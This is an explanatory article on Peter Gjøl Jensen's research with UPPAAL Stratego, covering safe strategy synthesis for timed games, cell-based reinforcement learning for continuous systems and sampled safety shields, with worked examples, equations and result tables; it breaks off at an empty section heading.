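# Peter Gjøl Jensen on shielded controllers and safe strategy learning with UPPAAL Stratego

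## Jensen and the tool UPPAAL Stratego

Peter Gjøl Jensen is a computer scientist at Aalborg University in Denmark. He works on software that automatically constructs controllers, such as programs that decide when a car should brake or a heat pump should run. A good controller keeps the system out of dangerous states and runs it efficiently. Formal methods, which use mathematics to prove properties of programs and machines, can establish safety for some systems. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, is good at finding efficient behaviour but does not guarantee safety. UPPAAL Stratego, a tool that Jensen and four Aalborg colleagues presented in 2015, combines the two methods.

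In his doctoral thesis at Aalborg, *Efficient Analysis and Synthesis of Complex Quantitative Systems* (2018), Jensen tried to make model checking and synthesis more practical for systems in which timing matters. Model checking verifies that a finished model meets a specification, while synthesis constructs a controller from the specification so that it is met. Kim Guldstrand Larsen supervised the thesis, with Jiří Srba as assistant supervisor. It collects eight co-authored papers, including the Stratego paper and one on a data structure that cut the memory needed for model checking by 60 to 70 percent on average, while slowing it by about 5 percent.

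Jensen was an assistant professor in October 2022, according to Aalborg University's *Homeowners can save a lot of money through intelligent heat pump control* (2022). By November 2025 he was an associate professor and had founded the heat-pump company CEDAR, according to Witten's *Hot idea* (2025). His conference profile, *Peter Gjøl Jensen*, lists his research interests as formal methods, reinforcement learning and distributed systems. His public record is technical, and he has made no known statement on AI alignment or catastrophic AI risk.

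Stratego grew out of UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems developed at Uppsala and Aalborg universities. Uppaal Stratego's *Contact Information* credits Jensen and five others with making the tool. He has also long worked on TAPAAL, a tool for Petri nets, which are models of concurrent systems in which tokens move between places. TAPAAL's *Contact Information* names him as a developer of two of its engines, one for discrete time and one for models without time. *TAPAAL HyperLTL* (Gonzalez, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for checking properties that compare several runs of a Petri net.

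### Average cost and the worst case

A small example on the UPPAAL website shows what Stratego is for. A traveller has 60 minutes to get from Aalborg to Sydney, with fictional travel times. Cycling takes 42 to 45 minutes. Driving takes up to 20 minutes in light traffic, which has a ten in eleven chance, but can take up to 140 minutes in heavy traffic. The traveller waits up to 6 minutes for the train and rides it for up to 35, but there is a one in eleven chance that it is cancelled. After a cancellation, the traveller can wait for another train or go home and choose again.

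This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which a controller picks actions and each action leads, at some cost, to a random next state. Here the state is the traveller's location and the time elapsed, the actions are the choices of transport, and the cost is the length of the trip in minutes. A strategy specifies which action or set of actions the controller may take in each state. A safety property is a set of allowed states that the system must never leave. The deadline is a safety property that allows every state except those in which the traveller is still on the way after more than 60 minutes.

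The expected cost of a strategy is an average over everything that chance might do. For an MDP with finitely many states, with $\sigma(s)(a)$ for the probability that strategy $\sigma$ picks action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s,a)(s')$ for the probability that $s'$ follows, and $C$ for the cost of the step, it satisfies

$$E_\sigma(s) = \sum_a \sigma(s)(a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a)(s')\,\bigl(C(s,a,s') + E_\sigma(s')\bigr)$$

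and equals zero once the system has reached a goal state. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, use the same equation for continuous states, with an integral in place of the inner sum. Reinforcement learning looks for a strategy with a low expected cost from the starting state. It simulates many runs, records what each choice led to, and shifts towards the choices that turned out cheap.

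On the trip to Sydney, a strategy learned only for speed takes the car. Even if every drive in light traffic took the full 20 minutes and every drive in heavy traffic the full 140, the average would be about 31 minutes, well below the bicycle's 42. In UPPAAL's simulations, the learned strategy averaged 15.4 minutes, compared with about 28 for a traveller who chooses at random. But it missed the deadline in about 6 percent of runs, twice the roughly 3 percent for random choice. This happened even though the learning worked correctly, because the equation weights each outcome by its probability, so a very bad outcome makes little difference to the sum if it is unlikely.

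Penalizing failure heavily does not guarantee a safe strategy. Brorholt and colleagues tried it on a model of a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion by hitting it. The penalty was 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball stop. The strategy that Stratego learned needed about 48 hits in two minutes on average, and it was still not safe. The penalty only counts toward an average, so a strategy that fails rarely enough can still have the best average, and training may include too few failures to affect what Stratego learns. A heavier penalty can also make the strategy wastefully cautious without ruling out failure.

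### From a model to a safe and cheap strategy

Stratego deals with the deadline separately, before any learning starts. David, Jensen and colleagues explain the procedure in *Uppaal Stratego*, the 2015 paper that introduced the tool, using the example of four people who share a newspaper. The newspaper has four sections: comics, sport, local news and economy. Each person wants to read them in a different order, and only one person can hold a section at a time. Reading times vary at random within fixed limits. One reader, for instance, takes between 10 and 11 minutes to read the sport section. Because nobody knows in advance when a section will come free, the readers need a strategy that reacts to what has happened so far, rather than a fixed timetable.

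The user draws this as a timed automaton, a diagram of locations (waiting for sport, reading sport) connected by arrows, with clocks that measure elapsed time. An arrow can have a condition on a clock, such as "at least 10 minutes", and can reset a clock to zero. Solid arrows are the controller's choices about who takes which section, while dashed arrows are moves by the environment, which determines when a reader finishes. The full model also includes probabilities for the reading times and a price, which here is a stopwatch that runs only while a reader waits. David and colleagues call this model a stochastic priced timed game.

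For the safety step, Stratego drops the probabilities and the prices. What remains is a timed game between the controller and an opponent who may choose any reading time within the limits, including the most inconvenient one. The tool then applies the methods of UPPAAL TIGA, an older member of the same family, to find a strategy that wins against every such opponent. Suppose Kim has a plane to catch in 60 minutes. On a poster about the tool, David, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *UPPAAL STRATEGO*, write the request as

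`strategy Travel = control: A<> Kim.Done && time <= 60`

The user writes `control` to request a strategy, and `A<>` means that the condition eventually holds on every possible run. For a property that must hold at every moment, the user writes `A[]` instead. The tool stores the result under the name `Travel`.

`Travel` is a most permissive strategy, meaning that it forbids no action it could safely allow. It may offer several actions in a state, all of which still let Kim catch the plane. If it offered only one action per state, the learning step would have nothing to optimise. David and colleagues note that most permissive strategies exist in timed games for safety properties and for goals with a deadline.

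Next the user brings the probabilities and prices back and lets the tool learn inside the limits that `Travel` sets. The query for getting Peter through the paper as early as possible is

`strategy PeterTravel = minE [<=60]: <> Peter.Done under Travel`

Here `minE` minimizes the expected value, `[<=60]` limits the length of the simulated runs, and `under Travel` removes every action that `Travel` forbids. The learner picks one of the remaining actions in each state. It uses a simulation-based method that Jensen and six others published in 2014. *SOS* (2019), a later paper on compact strategies, describes the same process in mathematical notation. The safe strategy maps each state to a set of actions, and the learner then uses the model restricted to those sets.

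Every run that is possible under `PeterTravel` is also possible under `Travel`, and every run under `Travel` gets Kim to the plane. The guarantee therefore holds regardless of how well the learner did or how many runs it saw. It also holds if the probabilities in the model are wrong, because the safety step never used them, though wrong probabilities can make the strategy inefficient. Wrong time limits can make Kim late, because the proof no longer applies if someone in the real world spends 15 minutes on a section that the model caps at 11.

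The last step is statistical model checking, which estimates a probability or an expected cost from many simulated runs, with a confidence interval. For example, the query `Pr[<=60](<> Jakob.Done) under PeterTravel` estimates how likely Jakob is to finish within the hour when the readers follow the strategy learned for Peter. David and colleagues estimated this probability at 0.9 or more. They also used ordinary model checking to show that, under the `Travel` strategy, Marius can never catch the plane with Kim.

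The keyword `under` connects these steps by applying a strategy to a later query. David and colleagues describe strategies as "first class citizens" of the query language, meaning that a user can name one, check it, refine it into another and compare the two. UPPAAL's *Syntax of Strategy Queries* shows the same pattern, in which a user computes `Safe`, verifies a property `under Safe`, then minimises a cost `under Safe` to get `SafeCheap`. The 2015 tool could run exact model checking only under strategies from the symbolic safety step, because a learned strategy did not have the form that the exact algorithm requires. For a learned strategy, users therefore had the inherited guarantee and statistical estimates, but could not prove anything further.

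For the trip to Sydney, UPPAAL computed a safe strategy for the 60-minute deadline and confirmed by model checking that the traveller always arrives in time. When the traveller chose randomly among the permitted actions, the trip took about 33 minutes on average. Learning within the safe strategy reduced the average to 22.4 minutes, mostly by taking the train and switching to the bicycle when the train failed. That is about 7 minutes longer than with the reckless strategy, which took 15.4 minutes. The simulations alone could only show that the chance of arriving on time was above 99 percent. Even if none of 500 runs arrived late, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

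### Why the safety step is exact for timed games

A timed game has infinitely many states, since a clock can show any real number. To solve it, the algorithm in effect starts with all allowed states and discards those from which the opponent can force the game out of the allowed set. Some of the remaining states may now lead only to discarded ones, so it discards these too, and repeats this until nothing changes. The controller can stay safe forever from the states that are left, and the moves that keep the game among them form the most permissive strategy. In *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*, Cassez, David and colleagues gave UPPAAL TIGA a version that works forwards from the starting state and can often stop long before it has explored the whole game.

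The procedure ends with an exact answer because all clocks run at the same rate. If one clock shows 3 and another shows 1, two minutes later they show 5 and 3, and the difference is still 2. A zone is a set of states defined by limits on the clocks and their differences, such as "the first clock is between 10 and 11, and leads the second by at most 4". When time passes or a clock returns to zero, the resulting states can still be described by limits of this kind. Once a clock has passed the largest number in the model's conditions, its exact value makes no difference, so finitely many zones are enough. The computer works with whole zones and never has to round or sample.

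This would not work if prices could influence the game, because the newspaper stopwatch runs in some locations and stops in others, so it does not keep pace with the clocks. Stratego avoids the problem by not letting any condition test a price. As the Uppaal Stratego website explains, price variables act only as monitors, and the safety step can ignore them. The restriction makes sense because, as Jensen points out in his thesis, synthesis is decidable for timed games, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a suitable controller exists, but undecidable in general for priced games.

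Differential equations are a more serious problem. The height of a falling ball changes at a rate that depends on its velocity, which is also changing, so the ball's states trace out curves that zones cannot describe. A better data structure would not make the method work in general, because the question of which states can follow which is undecidable for hybrid systems, where continuous change governed by differential equations is combined with sudden jumps. Brorholt and colleagues give this as the reason why nobody can compute an exact safety strategy for such systems in the same way.

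Sometimes a modeller can work around the problem by hand. In a cruise-control model on the UPPAAL website, a car must stay more than 5 units behind the one in front, and both cars choose their acceleration once per second. With random driving, the distance fell to 5 or less in about 85 percent of 100-second runs. For the safety step, the model replaces the differential equations with whole-number distances. It updates these each second using the average of the old and new relative speeds. This formula is exact when acceleration is constant during each second, and in a simulated 20-second run the two versions agreed at every whole second. Stratego solved the integer game, and learning then cut the average distance between the cars from 138 to 24. The safety proof is for the integer model, and it carries over to the continuous one only as far as the approximation is sound. For systems without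 such a formula, Jensen and colleagues later sampled the simulator instead, which is not exact.

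## Learning low-cost strategies in continuous state spaces

To learn which action has the lower cost in a given state, a reinforcement learning program has to try each action there several times. In a continuous state space it almost never returns to exactly the same state. A ball in flight, for example, has infinitely many possible combinations of height and velocity. In *Teaching Stratego to Play Ball*, Jaeger, Jensen and colleagues (2019) therefore divided the state space into finitely many boxes, called cells, and learned one cost estimate per action for each cell. Large cells mix states that call for different actions, but small cells each get too few samples, so their two algorithms start with a single cell and split it where the samples differ.

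The group preferred cells to linear formulas and neural networks for generalising from samples. It considered linear formulas too simple for the cost functions of physical systems, because these functions can have several peaks and valleys. Neural networks can represent such functions but are hard to verify. Cells are also flexible, and they resemble the zones that UPPAAL uses for model checking.

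### Bounds on the best possible cost

The underlying model is a Euclidean MDP, an MDP whose states form a closed and bounded set $S \subseteq \mathbb{R}^K$. It has a finite set of actions, a starting state, a set of goal states, a probability density $T(s,a)$ for the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and a cost $C(s,a,t)$ for moving from $s$ to $t$. The expected cost $E_\sigma(s)$ of a strategy $\sigma$ satisfies the same equation as in a finite-state MDP, with an integral over $S$ in place of the sum over next states.

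The unknown function appears on both sides of this equation, once inside the integral, and such equations rarely have a solution that anyone can write down. Cells replace the equation with a finite problem. From different points in a cell $\nu$, the same action may lead to another cell $\nu'$ with different probabilities and at different costs, so the finite problem keeps only the lowest and highest value of each. An optimistic calculation then assumes the most favourable values in those ranges:

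$$E^{\min}(\nu) = \min_a \inf_p \sum_{\nu'} p(\nu')\,\bigl(C^{\inf}(\nu,a,\nu') + E^{\min}(\nu')\bigr)$$

Here $p$ stands for any probability distribution that fits the ranges, and $C^{\inf}$ is the lowest cost. The pessimistic version, $E^{\max}$, uses the highest costs and the worst distribution, though the controller still picks the best action. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the true cost of the best strategy, from any state in the cell, lies between the two:

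$$E^{\min}(\nu) \le \inf_\sigma E_\sigma(s) \le E^{\max}(\nu) \quad \text{for every } s \in \nu$$

Splitting a cell can tighten these bounds but never loosen them. By Theorem 2, both bounds converge to the best cost as the size of the largest cell goes to zero, provided that $T$ and $C$ are continuous and every run ends within a fixed number of steps. The proof works backwards from the last step. In a small enough cell, all states have nearly the same transition probabilities and costs, so each step adds little to the gap between the bounds. Because the number of steps is limited, shrinking the cells makes the total gap arbitrarily small.

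### An example with one clock

Jaeger and colleagues illustrate this with a single clock $x$ that runs from 0 to 10. The goal is to get it above 9. Action $a$ costs nothing and resets the clock to 0, after which it advances to a random point between 0 and 10. Action $b$ costs 15 and does not reset the clock, which then advances to a random point between $x$ and 10. Either way, each unit that the clock advances costs 2. Action $b$ makes sense when the clock is already high, because a reset would lose that progress. The problem is to find the value of $x$ at which the controller should switch from $a$ to $b$.

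The paper's costs for this example come from simulation and learning, but the model is simple enough for an exact solution, which the paper does not give. The following derivation uses only the paper's definitions. Let $u = 10 - x$ be the distance to the top, and let $B(u)$ be the expected cost of choosing $b$ from there until the clock passes 9. The action costs 15, the clock then advances by $u/2$ on average at a price of 2 per unit, and the new distance is equally likely to be anything up to $u$. There is nothing more to pay once the distance is below 1. This gives

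$$B(u) = 15 + u + \frac{1}{u}\int_1^u B(w)\,dw$$

Multiplying by $u$ and differentiating leaves $B'(u) = 15/u + 2$. Since $B(1) = 16$, the solution is $B(u) = 14 + 15\ln u + 2u$. Substituting this into the equation for action $a$ gives the cost from the start of a strategy that switches at distance $U$:

$$\frac{100}{U} + 15 \ln U + U - 1$$

The derivative is zero when $U^2 + 15U - 100 = 0$, so the best distance is $U = 5$ and the controller should switch at $x = 5$.

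| Strategy | Cost in the paper | Exact cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 81.73 | 81.76 |
| Switch at 7 | 51.91 | 51.81 |
| Switch at 4.8 (learned) | 48.16 | 48.16 |
| Switch at 5 (optimal) | not given | 48.14 |

The paper calls the learned strategy optimal, which is very nearly right. Its switching point is off by 0.2, but this adds only about 0.02 to the cost, because the two actions cost almost the same near the best switching point.

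The bounds are much less precise with cells this coarse. For the three cells $[0,5]$, $(5,9]$ and $(9,10]$, the paper gives a lower bound of 23.6 and an upper bound of 152 on the best cost from the start. The lower bound treats every state in the middle cell as if the clock were at 9, where $b$ is certain to reach the goal and may cost only 15. The cost from the first cell then satisfies $E = \tfrac12 E + \tfrac25(10 + 15) + \tfrac1{10}\cdot 18$, which gives 23.6. The upper bound of 152 is valid but not the tightest the definition allows. It comes from choosing $b$ everywhere, and choosing $a$ in the first cell and $b$ in the second lowers it to 122. Theorem 2 does not directly cover this example, because the controller may reset the clock any number of times, so the number of steps has no fixed limit.

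### How the algorithms learn and split cells

Calculating the bounds requires the highest and lowest probabilities and costs in every cell. No algorithm can find these values in general for the stochastic hybrid systems that UPPAAL can simulate. Jaeger and colleagues therefore estimate costs from simulated runs, using two variants of the same procedure.

In the Q-learning variant, each action starts with one cell that covers the whole state space. All cost estimates are zero, and the strategy chooses among the actions at random. The algorithm simulates a run until it reaches a goal state, then goes back through the run from the last step to the first. If a step took action $\alpha$ in cell $\nu$, cost $c$ and led to state $s'$, the update is

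$$Q_\alpha(\nu) \leftarrow \Bigl(1 - \frac1F\Bigr) Q_\alpha(\nu) + \frac1F \Bigl(c + \min_{\alpha'} Q_{\alpha'}(s')\Bigr)$$

$Q_\alpha(\nu)$ is the estimated cost of taking $\alpha$ in $\nu$ and then continuing with the actions that currently have the lowest estimates. $Q_{\alpha'}(s')$ is the estimate for the cell that contains $s'$. $F$ is the number of visits to the cell, capped at 2 in the experiments. From the second visit on, each new sample makes up half of the estimate, so the influence of older samples fades quickly. Going backwards through a run lets a high cost at the end affect the estimates for the whole run at once. After each run, the algorithm turns the new estimates into probabilities for choosing actions in the next run. The final strategy takes the action with the lowest estimate in each state.

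The algorithm also considers one possible cut through each cell per dimension, for instance between velocities up to some value and velocities above it. For each half, it keeps the number of samples and a running mean and variance of their costs, so it never has to store the samples. It compares the halves with two measures. One, modelled on the t-test, detects differences between the means. The other is modelled on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, so it can also detect halves with similar means but different spreads.

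The algorithm needs more than one comparison to split a cell, because sampled costs fluctuate widely and successive samples depend on each other. It keeps a running tally of the differences it finds, giving recent ones more weight, and splits the cell when the tally passes a threshold. Each new cell takes the mean of its half as its initial estimate. If the samples fall too unevenly on the two sides of a cut, the algorithm may move the cut and restart its statistics. Jaeger and colleagues describe these tests as heuristics, since the models can violate the assumptions behind the usual statistics. They chose the thresholds in preliminary experiments.

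Each action has its own cells, which helps in the clock example. When the controller plays optimally afterwards, the cost of $a$ is 48.14 from any point up to 9 because $a$ resets the clock, so one cell would be enough there. The cost of $b$ falls from about 63 at $x = 0$ to 16 at $x = 9$, so an accurate estimate needs many cells.

M-learning, the other variant, first builds a model of the moves between cells. It counts how often each action led from one cell to another, averages the cost of each move, and calculates the $Q$-values from these figures. All past samples keep their full weight, so the estimates can settle after fewer runs. But when a cell splits, the algorithm has to relearn part of its model, and the calculation takes longer. Q-learning adapts faster to new cells because it gives old samples less weight.

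### The older batch method

Both variants replaced a method that David, Jensen and colleagues published in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* in 2014. Jensen and Taankvist had worked on the same problem in their master's thesis, *Learning Optimal Scheduling for Time Uncertain Settings*. The 2014 method learns in batches. It simulates a set of runs, keeps only the lowest-cost ones, and fits a new strategy to the choices made in them. It then tests that strategy on fresh runs. If several new strategies in a row bring no improvement, it restarts from random choice to avoid getting stuck. David and colleagues tried three techniques for fitting: a mean and covariance matrix for each action, logistic regression, and a tree that splits on clock values.

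On three small scheduling problems, the 2014 method found essentially the same strategies as an exact algorithm. It took at most 70 seconds, while the exact algorithm took between 176 and 8,547 seconds. In a small test process with a deadline, the lowest possible expected cost was 204. The three techniques came within about 2 of that, while choosing randomly among the permitted actions gave an expected cost of about 404.

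The older method's weakness is in how it filters runs. Suppose one action always costs 10, while another costs nothing in one run out of five and 100 in the rest, an average of 80. If the learner tries each action in 500 runs and keeps the 100 lowest-cost runs, nearly all of those will be runs in which the second action cost nothing, so the learner mostly sees evidence in favour of the worse action. Jaeger and colleagues believe this optimistic bias explains why the older method often failed to improve with more training.

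### Results on nine models

The 2019 experiments used one, two or three bouncing balls, two floor-heating models, two highway scenarios, and two models of a house's heating system from an industrial partner. The ball models penalise hits and stopped balls like the one described earlier, and one swing of the bat hits every ball in range. The highway controller has to avoid crashes for as long as possible, using 18 measurements of its speed and surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues trained each method 50 times with different random seeds and measured each strategy's average cost over 1,000 test runs. The table gives the median of those 50 results after 10,000 training runs. Lower costs are better, and they are comparable only within a row.

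| Model | Q-learning | M-learning | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball | 40 | 39 | 160 |
| Two balls | 76 | 102 | 6,015 |
| Three balls | 128 | 250 | 9,283 |
| Floorheating-1-5 | 278 | 267 | 310 |
| Floorheating-6-11 | 287 | 282 | 384 |
| Highway-3car | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| Highway-4car-overtake4 | 22 | 12 | 71 |
| House heating (sfhd-4500) | 26 | 22 | 35 |
| House heating (sfhd-9500) | 70 | 61 | 75 |

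The comparison favoured the older method, which could use up to the same number of extra runs to check its strategies during training. The table also reports only its best version for each setting. Even so, it did badly in the ball experiments. With one ball, its median cost rose from 88 after 2,500 runs to 160 after 10,000. David and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the method was guaranteed to converge to the best strategy, provided the controller always either acts at once or waits for the environment to move. The ball experiments show no sign of convergence within 10,000 runs.

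Highway-3car is the exception, because the older method had the lowest median cost there at every number of training runs tested. Its median cost was 0 after 100 runs, rose to 13 after 1,000, and then fell to 6. Jaeger and colleagues fairly describe this as divergence, but both new methods still had higher median costs after 10,000 runs. The older method also had the lowest median cost on both four-car highway and Floorheating-1-5 with only 100 training runs, so the advantage of the new methods depends partly on having enough runs.

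Neither new method is best in every case. Q-learning did better with two and three balls, perhaps because the costs there are too complicated for M-learning's explicit model. M-learning ended ahead on both heating systems and on the four-car highway. The published discussion also lists Highway-3car among M-learning's successes, but Q-learning is ahead there in the results table and in the discussion in an earlier draft by Jaeger and colleagues. More training did not always help the new methods. On the second house model, Q-learning's median cost rose from 59 after 1,000 runs to 70 after 10,000.

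Q-learning generally took 50 to 70 percent of the older method's computing time, and M-learning 70 to 85 percent. But on the highway models, M-learning took up to five times as long as Q-learning.

### What the theory leaves open

Jaeger and colleagues leave open whether their algorithms converge. Theorem 2 assumes that every cell shrinks towards zero size, but the algorithms split a cell only when its samples differ enough, so some cells may stay large forever. The theorem is also about exact bounds, while the algorithms use estimates from a limited number of runs.

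The paper also states that it does not directly address the safety of learned strategies. Any guarantee still has to come from Stratego's separate safety step.

Jaeger, Bacci and colleagues, including Jensen, made it possible to check some of the learned costs in a follow-up paper, *Approximating Euclidean by Imprecise Markov Decision Processes* (2020). They again replaced the continuous model with cells, but gave each action in a cell a set of possible probability distributions, from which an imagined adversary picks one. They proved that the resulting upper and lower bounds always contain the true best cost. They also extended the convergence result to the first $N$ steps of a process that may run forever. Convergence remains a conjecture for the total cost of an unlimited process, as in the clock example.

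It follows that if the cells are fine enough, some strategy that treats all states in a cell alike comes as close to the best one as desired, so the 2019 method's use of cells does not by itself rule out a good result. This does not guarantee that the learner finds such a strategy, and the 2020 paper tested whether it does on a small model. In the model, a walker has to cross a finish line before time runs out, and at each step moves either fast at a cost of 3 or slowly at a cost of 1, with some randomness in distance and time. The group let Stratego learn a strategy, then calculated the bounds for the cells it had produced.

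The learned costs mostly followed the bounds, but some fell outside them and were therefore certainly wrong. The learned strategy differed most from the calculated ones in states that the walker is unlikely to reach from the start, such as being far behind with little time left. All training runs began at the start, so they produced few samples from these states. As Jaeger and colleagues note in the 2020 paper, this need not matter for a controller that always begins at the start. It would matter if something pushed the system into one of the rarely sampled states. The check is also limited to systems with a complete mathematical model and a tractable calculation for the adversary, while the learner needs only a simulator.

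### Later versions of the learner

According to UPPAAL's *Changelog*, Q-learning and M-learning first appeared in Stratego in February 2019. The same version let users choose which variables the learner observes. In a query such as

`minE(cost) [<=10] { i } -> { d } : <> goal`

the learner treats each value of `i` separately and divides the range of `d` into cells, as UPPAAL explains in its current manual. Without such a list it considers the whole state. Leaving out irrelevant variables gives the learner fewer dimensions to split, but it can no longer tell apart states that differ only in what the user left out. A release in January 2022 added experimental support for external learning algorithms. The basic method has stayed in use: *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) still describes Stratego's learner as Q-learning that refines its cells during training.

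## How a shield is computed and what its guarantee covers

A shield is a strategy that allows only the actions judged safe in each state. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term in work on hardware designs too complex to verify, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning. Brorholt developed a first version of the Aalborg method for hybrid systems in a master's thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022), supervised by Jensen, Kim Guldstrand Larsen and Florian Lorber. These four and Christian Schilling published the full method in 2023.

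### Solving a game between cells

In the bouncing-ball model, the state is the ball's height and velocity. Every 0.1 seconds the player either hits the ball or does nothing. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres up, and each bounce leaves the ball with a random 85 to 97 percent of its speed. The ball counts as stopped when it is within a centimetre of the ground and moves no faster than 1 metre per second. The player has to act long before that, because a ball that no longer rises to 4 metres will certainly stop.

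Brorholt and colleagues divide the plane of heights and velocities into square cells. They write $\mu \xrightarrow{a} \mu'$ if at least one state in cell $\mu$ can end up in cell $\mu'$ when the controller takes action $a$ and one control period passes. These arrows define a safety game, in which the controller picks an action and an opponent picks any cell that the action can reach, however unlikely that outcome is. The safe cells are the largest set $\mathbb{S}$ that satisfies

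$$\mathbb{S} = \varphi^{\mathcal{A}} \cap \{\mu \mid \exists a\; \forall \mu' : \mu \xrightarrow{a} \mu' \Rightarrow \mu' \in \mathbb{S}\}$$

Here $\varphi^{\mathcal{A}}$ is the set of cells that lie entirely within the safety property. As in a timed game, the algorithm starts with these cells and repeatedly discards those without a safe action. It always finishes because there are finitely many cells. In the ball model, the first cells discarded form a small patch of low speeds just above the ground. The unsafe area then grows until it includes every state from which the player can no longer save the ball.

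The shield allows an action in a safe cell if every cell the action can lead to is also safe. In the ball model, it allows both actions in most safe cells, but only a hit in a narrow band above 4 metres. The shield is the most permissive strategy for the chosen grid, though a finer grid may allow more.

Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper shows that if $\nu$ is a safe strategy for the game between cells, then $\sigma(s) = \nu([s])$ is a safe strategy for the original continuous system, where $[s]$ is the cell that contains $s$. This holds because every possible move from one state to another corresponds to an arrow between their cells, so a strategy that is safe for every sequence of arrows is also safe for every run of the original system.

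The theorem covers only runs that start in a safe cell, and only the moments when the controller acts. As Brorholt notes in the thesis, the ball may pass through an unsafe cell between two decisions as long as it is not in one at the next decision. If a property must hold at every instant, the model has to keep a record of any violation until the next decision.

### Replacing exact reachability with samples

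To draw the arrows correctly, the algorithm must determine whether any of the infinitely many states in one cell can reach another cell. For a ball that the player does not hit, this is a polynomial problem of finding whether some combination of height, velocity, moment of impact and loss of speed takes the ball from the first cell to the second. An algorithm can always solve such problems, but the time it needs may grow doubly exponentially. If the equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, the problem becomes undecidable. In the thesis, Brorholt tried to solve the ball's equations symbolically in Maple, a mathematics program. This worked for a ball in free flight, but once a bounce was possible, the intermediate formulas ran to hundreds of lines.

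The 2023 method uses simulation instead. It places $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, so a cell in $k$ dimensions gets $n^k$ points. For the ball, $n = 4$ gives 16 points. The algorithm simulates each action from each point for one control period and draws an arrow to every cell where a simulation ends. It can sample a random quantity as another dimension, or use the worst value if the modeller knows it. For the ball, the worst case is the bounce that loses the most speed. The authors call this the "barbaric method", a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

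Using more points makes the arrows more accurate but takes longer, especially in systems with many dimensions. In a model of an oil pump, the method took 32 minutes with $n = 2$ and more than five hours with $n = 4$.

### Two opposite errors

Coarse cells add behaviour that cannot happen. In the thesis, Brorholt gives the example of the walker, who must cover a distance of 1 in less than 1 unit of time. A fast step covers at least 0.13 and takes at most 0.09, so a walker who always moves fast always arrives in time. But with cells of size 0.05, no action counts as safe at the start, because the opponent can place the walker anywhere in the current cell at each step. In the worst case, a fast step then advances the walker by two cells in distance and two in time, so distance never gets ahead of time. With cells of size 0.02, the worst case is six cells of distance for five of time, and the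 start becomes safe.

Sampling, by contrast, can miss moves that do happen. The shield may then allow an action that leads to an unsafe state from some point between the samples. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that every possible move has an arrow, so the theorem does not cover a shield computed by sampling.

Brorholt and colleagues measured how often sampling fails to predict where the ball ends up. They drew 100 million random states, simulated a random action from each, and checked whether the algorithm had predicted the resulting cell. With $n = 3$ and cells no larger than 1, the prediction was right more than 99 percent of the time. A two-minute run has 1,200 decisions, so an error rate of 1 percent would mean about a dozen unpredicted moves per run. Most of these should do no harm, because neighbouring cells usually allow the same actions. In the thesis, increasing the number of points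 per cell from 16 to 256 changed the allowed actions in only 88 of 520,000 cells and made the shield stricter.

A model of a voltage converter shows both errors. With a cell size of 0.05 and $n = 2$, the algorithm produced a shield. With $n = 3$, it found more arrows, and the initial state no longer had a safe action. If the simulator is accurate, every arrow the algorithm finds is real, so the exact game on this grid has no safe strategy from the initial state either. The $n = 2$ shield therefore exists only because sampling missed some moves, although the researchers found no unsafe run when they tested it. With a cell size of 0.02, the algorithm produced a shield for every $n$ they tried, which suggests that the coarse grid caused the failure at $n = 3$ and that the converter can be kept safe.

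The authors give two reasons why sampled shields work well in practice. Sampling can be made very accurate, and the cells make the shield more cautious, which often compensates for small gaps in the arrows. Both reasons are plausible, but neither proves that a particular shield is safe.

### Comparison with a provably safe shield

JuliaReach, a reachability analysis tool, computes sets that are certain to contain every state the system can reach. These sets may be too large, but that only gives the opponent extra moves, so Theorem 1 still applies. Brorholt and colleagues used JuliaReach to build a provably safe shield for the ball and compared it with their own sampled shields. They tested the sampled shields with an agent that picks actions at random, because a trained agent may have learned to avoid danger and so rarely need the shield to correct it.

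| Cell size | Method | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n = 2$ | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, $n = 4$ | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n = 2$ | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling, $n = 4$ | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Provably safe |

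With a cell size of 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that a safe strategy exists. At 0.01 it succeeded, but it took about 130 times as long as sampling with $n = 4$. The two shields largely agree, and the one from JuliaReach is slightly stricter. The comparison favours JuliaReach because the ball's motion between bounces follows linear equations, which are easier to analyse than nonlinear ones. A proof is therefore possible for a system as small as the ball, but it takes two days. The paper does not attempt one for its larger models.

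### What a million safe runs show

The authors ran the random agent under each shield for a million runs. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^N$. A two-sided 99 percent confidence interval leaves half a percent at each end, so its upper limit is the value of $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^N = 0.005, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p \approx \frac{5.3}{N}$$

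After a million runs without a failure, the probability of failure is below about 0.00053 percent per run. This agrees with the paper's figure of at least 99.9995 percent safety for the cruise control, the converter and the oil pump. For the ball, the paper gives 99.9999 percent, which does not follow from a million runs and would require about 5.3 million.

The limit applies to one run, which lasts two minutes for the ball. A failure rate just below that limit would still allow one failure in about 260 days of continuous play.

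It also applies only to the agent in the test. Another agent visits different states and may often reach a gap in the shield that the random agent almost never reaches. The random agent also hits the ball often, which helps keep it bouncing. In the thesis, Brorholt ran a harsher test with an agent that never chooses to hit, so every hit comes from the shield. That agent also had no failures, but in far fewer runs.

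### UPPAAL Coshy

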